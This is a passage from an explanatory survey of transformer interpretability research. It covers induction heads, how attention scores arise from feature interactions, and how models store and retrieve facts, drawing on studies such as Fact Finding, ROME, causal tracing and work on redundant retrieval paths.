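A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "Sally" would contain nothing about the word before it. It can only copy earlier tokens that are generally plausible after the current one. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model did a lot of this simpler copying.

To check their account, they gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still gave weight to the right positions. Random tokens have no learned tendency to follow one another, so the heads must have relied on the repetition in the prompt. One token can therefore become a cue for another even if the two never occurred together in training. (A later section covers what happens when copying from the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge.)

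Induction heads also show that attention weights can be informative for one head and misleading for another. The induction head's weights give a good explanation of why the model predicts "Sally". The previous-token head's weights seem to show only that it copies from the neighbouring word. The prediction depends on this copying, but seeing that requires knowing how the next layer uses the result.

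### Why a head gives weight to a particular word

In a large model, matching may involve much more than the identity of a token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated what produces the attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the vector space, which researchers give a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", based on the texts in which it is active.

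A score is a product of two vectors, so when both are written as sums of features, the score expands into one term for each pairing of a feature from one vector with a feature from the other. If the vector at the current position is f₁ + f₂ and the vector at the earlier position is g₁ + g₂, the score is the sum of four terms: f₁ with g₁, f₁ with g₂, f₂ with g₁ and f₂ with g₂. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the score. In practice there are many more terms, including some for the part of each vector that the features don't capture.

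In one prompt, the first sentence mentioned visits to Aunt Sally and the second broke off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continued with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" through two matches based on meaning, a general one for any name and a more specific one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the prompt instead contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the heads also used an exact match between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", as in the simple mechanism.

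To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the query-key calculation of the selected heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The name was still in the prompt, and the edit did not change what the heads would copy from it, but the heads no longer gave it enough weight. When the researchers froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads normally make up for the loss.

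Learned associations can also affect the weights directly. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads gave more weight to "banana" when the colour in the question fitted, and another group did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". In this case the link between banana and yellow acted in the QK circuit, where it determined which heads were active. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

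The method explains scores better than it explains weights. A position's weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, and finding out why a head gave a competing word less weight still takes manual inspection. The examples are individual prompts, and the researchers expect the same heads to have other roles in other texts. Later researchers have looked for simpler descriptions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify small sets of dimensions through which earlier components cause a head to give weight to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

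### Several cues for the same word

A prompt often contains several cues for the same answer, and a model may not use them equally. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studies this in two early transformers. GPT-2 is a causal model, while BERT fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. The paper uses short Wikipedia biographies with two to six words that indicate the person's gender, such as a first name, "actress" or "his". The models had to supply the last pronoun, and the analysis covers only the cases they got right.

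For every biography, the researchers made a second version in which all the cues had the opposite gender. They then replaced the value vector at one cue with the one from the second version, kept the attention weights unchanged, and measured how far the probability of the right pronoun fell. In BERT the first cue mattered most. In GPT-2 the later cues mattered more, except in texts with only two cues, which were the person's first and last names. In those texts the first name had the larger effect, because a surname gives little information about gender.

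A second method, which set each value vector to zero and measured the change in the vector at the pronoun's position, gave similar results, as did the correction for the length of the values. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the difference between the two models.

GPT-2 is a causal model, so its vector at the last cue can already contain information from earlier cues. Replacing the value at the last cue may therefore remove information that came from several words, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that the last cue was the original source. The last cue is also usually the closest to the pronoun, so the effects of order and distance are hard to separate in this experiment.

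### The position of a cue

In ordinary text, words at different positions also differ in meaning. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Beyond Semantics* by using random tokens. They tested four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and three state-space or recurrent models (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma). State-space models keep a fixed-size running summary instead of accessing every earlier position.

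In the first experiment, the same random "anchor" token occurred between 3 and 40 times in a prompt, each time followed by different random tokens, and once more at the end. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier anchor, and averaged the results over thousands of prompts. Because of this averaging, a difference between early and late positions can't come from the particular tokens in those positions.

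All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the anchor, a tendency known as serial recall. The probabilities were small because the prompt has many possible continuations and gives no reason to choose among them. In Mistral, the probabilities fell from several percent with three anchors to a few tenths of a percent with forty.

The effect of position differed from model to model. Mistral favoured continuations near the end of the prompt, Falcon-Mamba those near the beginning, and RecurrentGemma those at either end over the middle. Gemma 2 favoured the middle when there were few anchors and positions closer to the end when there were many. These patterns did not distinguish the transformers from the other models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that the weight transformers place on the first tokens by default may strengthen their preference for early positions, but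 did not test this.

The second experiment required the model to combine two cues. The prompt contained five three-token sequences, about 200 random tokens apart. Each had its own first token, the shared anchor in the middle and its own final token. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one sequence, and the model had to predict the third. Because all five sequences shared the anchor, the model needed the token before it to identify the right one.

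The four transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the highest probability to the right token in most cases. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for sequences near the end. Wrong continuations often gained some probability too, presumably because they followed the same anchor. In Bajaj and colleagues' more detailed results, recall in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma was generally best for sequences near the end of the prompt and weaker for earlier ones, though they describe recall as weakest for sequences in the middle, similar to the "lost in the middle" effect others have found in long documents.

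The researchers then switched off the heads that behaved most like induction heads, between 1 and 100 per model, and compared this with switching off the same number of random heads. Serial recall fell more without the induction heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions were small, and all involved ten heads or fewer. Switching off 100 induction heads in Llama lowered its average probability for the tokens after the anchors by 0.022 percentage points, while switching off 100 random heads made almost no difference. Some serial recall usually remained, so the selected heads are probably not the only components involved.

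The state-space and recurrent models have no induction heads of the same kind, so the researchers ranked their channels (single dimensions of a layer's output) by estimated effect on recall. Switching off the top 5% reduced serial recall by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. The difference was smaller in RecurrentGemma, at 68% for the top channels and 43% for random ones. RecurrentGemma mixes recurrent and attention layers, so it is a weaker test of what a model can do without attention. The results for the two Mamba models suggest that a network can learn to copy what followed an earlier cue without attention heads.

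## How a name in the prompt calls up stored facts

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of Google DeepMind posts on how a model looks up facts about people, uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neither half of the name is enough to find the sport, because many athletes are named Michael and several have the surname Jordan. Attention copies only from earlier positions, so "Jordan" is the first position where the model can combine the two names.

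In most accounts, attention heads in the first few layers copy information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, and the MLPs at that position then combine the two tokens and add facts about the person, such as his sport and his team. Geva and colleagues use the term "enrichment" for this addition of facts to the vector at the subject's last token. Later attention heads then carry the requested fact to the end of the prompt, as the next section describes.

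### An MLP as a set of keys and values

An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each of its neurons. If x is the vector that goes into the MLP, and σ is the non-linear function, then

MLP(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ · x) vₙ

Here kᵢ is the list of weights going into neuron i, and vᵢ is the list of weights going out of it. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x matches the pattern in kᵢ. The neuron then adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream, and otherwise it adds little or nothing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, credit a 2021 paper by Geva, Schuster and colleagues with the idea of treating the first set of weights as keys and the second as the values stored under them. (These have nothing to do with the keys and values in attention.)

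Suppose x has one direction that stands for "the first name is Michael" and another for "the surname is Jordan". A neuron adds x's values along the two directions, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU, a common function that sets negative results to zero.

| Name | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
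| Keith Smith | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only for the full name. If its outgoing weights point towards "plays basketball" and "played for the Chicago Bulls", it adds both facts to the vector at "Jordan".

The non-linear function is essential here. Let f be a score for "plays basketball" that simply adds up a contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

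because both sides contain the same four contributions. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a high score for both of them would force a high score on at least one of the two made-up names.

In Beckmann's simplified walk-through of the same example, the incoming weights recognise the name, the non-linear function suppresses weak matches, and the outgoing weights retrieve the facts. He warns that a real model won't have a neuron for every person. Models represent many more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. The weights can still link the direction for "Michael Jordan" to the direction for "basketball", but no single neuron has to correspond to either. The formula still holds because it is matrix multiplication written out term by term, but that doesn't establish whether the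 individual terms mean anything to a person, which *Fact Finding* investigated.

### Which layers look up an athlete's sport

The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do the task well. They started with several thousand athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability of more than 50%. They note that this probably let in some athletes whose sport the model had guessed. Every prompt began with an example about golf, to avoid favouring any of the three sports.

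They then removed parts of the model to see which the task needed. Removing attention in either of the first two layers (0 and 1) ruined the lookup, while replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little damage. The model therefore seems to have mostly combined the name's tokens after two layers. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace this stage with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname, and keep reasonable accuracy.

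The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup. The team measured this with a probe built from the model's own weights. It combines the transformation applied by the attention head that contributes most to the final answer, in layer 16, with the unembedding columns for the three sports. When the probe replaced the rest of the model at the last name token, it gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Applied to the vector after layer 6, it was right for about 90%. When the team also removed attention from layer 2 onwards, accuracy after layer 6 was 85%, and it reached 94% when they included more of the later MLPs. They think those later MLPs mainly strengthen a fact that is already there.

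In early layers, the vector at the end of a name depends mostly on the name itself rather than the words before it. When the Google DeepMind team gave the model only an athlete's name, the probe could still identify the sport fairly accurately. Adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" didn't substantially change the vector either, although the team gives no figure for this. The team compares the vector to an embedding that covers several tokens, because the model seems to look up what it has stored about Michael Jordan whether or not the prompt is about sport.

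To see if early layers treat other words in the same way, the team removed all but the last five tokens before a given point in ordinary passages, then compared the vectors at that point with and without the removed text. The vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers. It was highest for words and pieces of words, and lower for punctuation and very common words. Even with ten tokens of context, the vectors usually weren't identical, so early layers do use some information from further back. A cue earlier in the prompt could therefore influence a name's vector in these layers, but in this model most of its effect has to come in later layers.

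### Why the neurons were hard to interpret

The layers that look up the sport are known, but the Google DeepMind team considers itself to have mostly failed to work out how they do it. The team began with the simplest idea, that a set of neurons each works like the one in the table above. Each neuron would detect certain full names directly from the tokens and add everything the model has stored about those people. The team tested three consequences of this idea, and all three were false.

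The model did significantly worse when the team cut the connections between the five MLPs, especially those leading out of layer 2. This suggests that some neurons use the results of earlier MLPs instead of working directly from the tokens.

The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, and removed the neurons one at a time to measure how much each mattered for each fact. For almost every pair of facts, a neuron's importance for one had hardly any relation to its importance for the other. The only moderate correlation was between the neurons' importance for the year he entered the NBA (1984) and for the year of one of his Olympic appearances (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

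The third test asked where the two halves of the name are combined. For a neuron with average activity E, the team calculated

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

This is zero if the neuron adds the two names' effects and positive if it responds to their combination. In the neurons that directly affect the predicted sport, typically about 23% of the excess came from the neuron's own non-linear function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier MLPs must have done part of the combining.

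A more complicated hypothesis did better. The first of these MLPs may hash each name, scrambling it into a code nearly unrelated to that of any other name, even one with the same first name. The later MLPs would then look up the code. Hashing would solve the problem with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the code for a full name would no longer be a sum of two parts. The team found that the MLPs' outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing this additive structure.

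However, a trained probe could read the sport increasingly well throughout these layers, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure hashing would hide the sport completely until the lookup began. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for athletes' real names than for random combinations of the same first names and surnames. Hashing without stored knowledge would not produce this difference. The team concluded that partial hashing fits the evidence but is extremely hard to disprove.

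Neuron 6045 in layer 5 had a fairly clear role. In random pairs of one baseball player and one athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model does use it. But in Wikipedia text it was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping", so responding to baseball players is only part of what it does.

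In a later post, Google DeepMind argues that the failure should not be surprising. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers hardly helps predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A task like this has no general rule, so there are no meaningful intermediate results for researchers to find. Each neuron is just a list of numbers, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and training has adjusted the lists so that their sum gives the right answer for each person.

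This argument is plausible, but it applies fully only to pure memorisation. The authors accept that a surname alone sometimes gives a clue to an athlete's sport, and that the cultural origin of a name may too. The study also had only 1,500 athletes to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit the data. It establishes only that, for this task, the model spreads the lookup over several layers and the obvious one-neuron account is wrong.

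### Tracing a fact by damaging the prompt

Meng and colleagues had approached the question from the other direction a year earlier, by asking which internal vectors are enough to rescue a fact after the name has been damaged. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal vectors. The model predicts "Seattle".
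2. Run it again, adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved vectors at one position and layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector matters.

They did this for 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of these points. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

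Restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. When the researchers restored a vector in a low layer but held the MLPs at that position in their damaged state, most of the benefit disappeared. Holding attention in its damaged state had no comparable effect. A restored vector in a low layer evidently helps because later MLPs turn it into something more useful.

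From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers add stored facts at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any given fact.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

If a single MLP can store a fact, it should be possible to change the fact by changing that MLP. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and used it, for example, to make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

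ROME changes only the second matrix of one MLP, W, and treats the whole pattern of neuron activity as the key, where the formula above has one key per neuron. If k is this pattern, the MLP's output is Wk. The method has three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the subject. The researchers placed "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaged the neuron activity at its last token.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it is the MLP's output at that position. A search procedure adjusts v* until it does, while trying to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
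3. Change W so that it produces v* for k* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals the required v*. In the simple case where C is the identity matrix, the output for another key k changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by (k* · k) / (k* · k*). A key at right angles to k* is unaffected, while one that overlaps with it by a tenth receives a tenth of the change. The edit therefore stays specific only if different subjects have clearly different keys.

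On a standard set of 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer to 22.2% before editing and 99.8% after ROME had edited the corresponding fact. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence for the theory. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a collection of false statements that would not have appeared in the model's training data, such as the one about the Space Needle. A good edit has to carry over to other wordings of the statement without changing the model's answers about similar subjects. They report that ROME managed both, while the other methods did badly on one or the other.

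These results show that a middle MLP can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the original fact was stored there. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a new vector pointing strongly towards "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle", whichever part of the model produced "Seattle".

### When the traced layer and the best layer to edit differ

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well the fact can be edited there. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already answered correctly. ROME usually edits layer 6 in this model, a choice based on average tracing results. But many individual facts traced to layers outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20.

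They measured an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13, although they should rise together if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edited layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

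ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so most facts left little room for improvement, and the difference between the last layer and the others probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. Such high scores at nearly every layer make a weak correlation likely. But they also fit poorly with the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place, because editing a layer with hardly any tracing effect worked about as well as editing one with a large effect. The results were similar with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

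They also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results were related to success in only one, which they designed to resemble tracing. In that one, the edit had to restore the true answer when the subject's embeddings were noisy. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Causal tracing may still show fairly accurately where information about the answer is present during a run, but it doesn't show which weights to change.

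### Several routes to the same fact

One possible reason for the mismatch is that a fact isn't stored in a single layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German".

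Their first intervention, locking, finds the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. The researchers take the vectors at the name's tokens after a given layer and copy them into all higher layers, which stops further processing at those positions while the rest of the model runs as usual. The completion layer is the earliest layer at which they can do this and the model still answers "German". It averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, but for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or even 20. These averages agree fairly well with *Fact Finding*, where the sport was mostly available by layer 6.

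The second intervention, isolating, tests which of the layers up to that point are needed. The researchers also run the model on a second prompt, here about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The second name must be of the same type, have the same number of tokens and appear in the same position. They then choose a set of layers and pass Merkel's vectors through only those. The output of each chosen layer goes straight into the next chosen one, and the skipped layers receive Gates's vectors. If the model still predicts "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

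A search procedure builds the set of layers by always taking the longest jump that works. In the researchers' illustration, the completion layer is 9. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English". Jumping to layer 4 works, and the next successful jump is from there to layer 8. The researchers call the result a minimal path, meaning that none of its layers can be left out, though a shorter path may exist.

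Counting the embedding, the paths averaged 5.91 layers in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen (coincidentally also Qwen's average completion layer), so most facts needed several layers. At least one layer was skipped in 33.1% of LLaMA's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. The title's "non-contiguous" therefore fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of the paths used every layer up to completion.

A path consists of whole layers, each with attention and an MLP. Some of these layers may be necessary because they join the tokens of the name or convert a vector into a form that a later layer can use, so the number of layers in a path isn't the number of places that store part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow for this in their definition, but their method doesn't separate the different kinds of work.

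#### Alternative paths

The researchers then repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the completion layer. In 80.1% of cases in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, they found a different path that also led to the right answer. These paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in LLaMA and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much deeper in the model, at an average layer of 13.93 and 18.06 respectively. They also skipped far more layers.

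About a third of the prompts in each model (35.4% in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen) had at least one working combination that started on one path and finished on the other. Different layers can therefore sometimes perform the same function, and one layer on the main path may correspond to several on the alternative.

To find out what in a path the answer depends on, the researchers tested the vector at its end in four ways. They (1) replaced it and the vectors in all later layers at the name's position with Gates's vectors, (2) kept it for the later layers but used Gates's vectors in all earlier layers, (3) put it in every layer of the path and every later layer, and (4) put it in all layers. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer after each change.

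| Change | LLaMA, main | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector replaced | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Final vector kept only for later layers | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Final vector in path layers and later layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Final vector in all layers | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The final vector was almost always necessary, but in roughly half the cases on the main path it wasn't sufficient. Attention can also move information from the name to later words in earlier layers, before the model has finished processing the name. In a separate test, 50.1% of LLaMA's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's depended on at least one such transfer. About 15% of all paths needed one as early as layer 0, where the model can hardly have worked out the answer yet. The researchers didn't expect this.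 The later words may sometimes receive only the name, with the model looking up the fact at those words instead.

Both that possibility and word order matter for the simple account in which all facts about a subject gather at its last token. Most of these prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the vectors at the name can already depend on "mother tongue". Prompts with the opposite order showed no clear difference, except that the paths in LLaMA ended later, but there were too few of them to settle whether the model adds the same facts to a name regardless of the question.

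The researchers also found little sign of a separate step in which the model first identifies the person. They tried to recover the full name from the vectors along each path by inserting them into another prompt, but this worked for only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. Either recall doesn't require a recognisable "this is Angela Merkel" vector, or this method often fails to find it.

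#### Whether the model uses its backup paths

It is unclear how much the alternative paths matter in ordinary use. Hochman and colleagues showed that a model can answer by these paths when they force it to, but they say it may not use the deeper layers for this in a normal run. The paths might just be remnants of training. Their search was not exhaustive, so there could be many more paths.

Some of the results depend on how the skipped layers are filled. When the researchers replaced Gates's vectors with the most recent vector from Merkel's own path, the path lengths stayed almost the same. The main paths in LLaMA averaged 5.88 steps instead of 5.91. But the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The amount of processing needed to recall a fact therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of the model, while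 the depth of the alternative paths is partly a product of the experiment.

The researchers suggest that their findings explain the dispute over editing. If a name has to pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them that the model needs, wherever the fact is stored. That fits what Hase and colleagues found, but neither group tested it by editing facts along the paths. Still, the view that a given fact is stored in a particular MLP looks too simple for these two models, even though they usually finish looking the fact up early.

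### How many facts the weights can hold

Spreading facts over many neurons and layers makes them hard to find, but it can be an efficient way to store them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) treats a set of facts as a table that assigns one value to every key, such as a capital to every country. By the paper's definition, an MLP stores the table if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value's vector than with any other value's. In a language model, this amounts to giving the right token the highest logit.

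A counting argument gives the minimum space this takes. With K keys and V possible values, there are V × V × … × V = Vᴷ different tables. Weights with a total of B bits can be in at most 2ᴮ different states. To be able to store any of the tables, they must have at least as many states as there are tables, so

B ≥ K × log₂ V

Recording which of three sports each of the 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. The five MLPs that look up the sport have around 250 million weights, so this one kind of fact needs only a tiny part of their capacity. A million facts, each with 50,000 possible answers, would take at least 15.6 million bits, or just under 2 megabytes.

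Several earlier studies that Dugan and colleagues cite suggest that trained language models come within a constant factor of this limit. The number of facts they can store grows roughly in proportion to their parameter count. Nobody had designed an MLP by hand that provably did as well. Nichani and colleagues (2024) came closest, but the capacity per parameter that their construction guarantees falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the eleventh power of the logarithm of the number of facts.

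Dugan and colleagues reduced this gap with a two-part design. An encoder turns each key into a short code for the right value, and a linear decoder expands the code into a full-length output vector. The code can be short because the output only has to score higher with the right value than with the others, not reproduce the value's vector exactly. For some sets of vectors, this design reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, and in experiments it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the design by Nichani and colleagues.

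How much an MLP can store also depends on how the value vectors are arranged. In an extreme case, two values are represented by the numbers 1 and 2, and the model selects the value whose product with the MLP's output is larger. An output of −1 selects the first value, because the products are −1 and −2. An output of 1 selects the second value, even though it matches the first, because the products are 1 and 2. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of how easily each value can be separated from the rest in this way, and it almost perfectly predicted the required MLP size for both trained and constructed MLPs.

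They also found a trade-off between the number of facts an MLP can hold and how well the rest of a transformer can use them. In small single-layer transformers, they could replace the MLP with one containing different facts, and the model gave the new answers without further training. Its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed a tenth of the facts at once, replacing the MLP worked much better than ROME and similar methods. But these models have only one MLP, whereas the evidence from LLaMA and Qwen suggests that a large model needs several layers for most facts.

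#### Facts in the vector for the name

A transformer can store facts in the vectors that represent subjects instead of in the MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describes a mechanism in which each subject's vector already contains its attributes, and the MLP selects the one that matches the relation in the prompt. In the simplest version, the vector is divided into blocks for attributes such as birthplace, occupation and native language, and the relation determines which block the MLP lets through.

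For N subjects and R relations, they prove that vectors of length 6R log(N) + 1 are enough, and the MLP's width also needs to grow only in proportion to R log N. Going from a thousand subjects to a million doubles log N, so the vectors need to be only about twice as long. Every subject still has its own vector, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of the key-value design. But most of them are now in the embedding table, where the model reads only one row at a time, instead of in an MLP that it has to compute in full.

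Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts, and the models learned much the same solution. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors, built to represent a completely different set of facts. The MLP selected the right answers without retraining. Dugan and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, in which the facts changed when the MLP did.

The two designs may describe different stages of a large model. "Michael Jordan" has no single row in the embedding table, so the early layers have to build its vector from two tokens, which requires a lookup. Later layers can then use a selection step that takes little computation. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly suggest that, for names of several tokens, the structure they describe might appear in intermediate layers.

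The counting argument also limits how much redundancy a model can have. If the alternative paths in LLaMA and Qwen were complete second copies of the facts, those facts would take up twice the space. This would be consistent with the finding that trained models store facts at nearly the best possible rate, because that finding holds only up to constant factors like 2. But the finding would rule out a separate copy for each of a large and growing number of paths, so those paths would have to share most of their weights.

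## How the words of the question select one fact

By the end of the name "Joe Montana", a model's vector holds many facts about him. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this vector in layer 22 of GPT-J and found "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" among the highest-ranked tokens. They repeated this with about 1,200 prompts each in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the end of a subject's name were words that Wikipedia uses in passages about that subject. A prompt such as "Joe Montana plays the sport of" needs only one of these facts, and the model has to use the other words in the prompt to select it.

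### Information about the relation arrives first

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when each part of the prompt reaches the last position. They chose prompts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly, then blocked attention from the last position either to the subject's tokens or to the other earlier tokens, which express the relation. They blocked it in a group of neighbouring layers at a time, 9 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL or 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, and repeated the test at different depths.

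Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the relation lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in information about the relation first and the subject later.

A likely reason is that the subject takes longer to process. In another experiment, Geva and colleagues replaced some of the vectors that later attention layers read with their versions from an early layer. The heads then retrieved the answer much less often if the replaced vectors were the subject's, but the effect was weaker for the other words. Those words' vectors seem to be usable after very little processing, while the subject's must first be enriched.

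The order in which information about the subject and the relation arrives doesn't depend on which comes first in the sentence. In prompts such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", where the relation starts before the subject, information about the subject still arrived in the same layers. Blocking the relation had a larger effect in these prompts, spread over more layers. However, GPT-style models react strongly to any block on the first token, whatever it is. Leaving that token accessible reduced the largest drop from blocking the subject from 60% to 40%, but the two peaks stayed in the same order, so the order is better established than the size of the effects.

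Knockout can also miss information that moved between two positions before the blocked layers. Blocking the relation in one layer of GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference, so information about the relation probably reaches the last position over several layers.

### What the attention heads extract

The heads could copy everything in the subject's vector to the last position, with later layers selecting the requested attribute, or they could copy mainly that attribute. To distinguish these cases, Geva and colleagues converted the attention output at the last position into a ranking of tokens. If the top token in some layer was the model's final answer, they counted this as an extraction.

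Attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The MLPs at the same position did so for 31.3% and 41%. At the point of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads must do more than pass on whatever is most prominent there.

Some attention heads store links between subjects and attributes in their weights. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps "Finland" to "Finnish" and "Chicago" to "Illinois". For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The test is rough because it used the tokens' embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads receive as input.

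Geva and colleagues concluded that the vector at the last position already contains the relation and acts as a query, which the attention heads use to extract the matching attribute from the subject. If so, the model selects the fact in one step. But a ranking of tokens for a whole attention layer doesn't show what each head contributes, or whether the relation also raises the answer's logit by itself.

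### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

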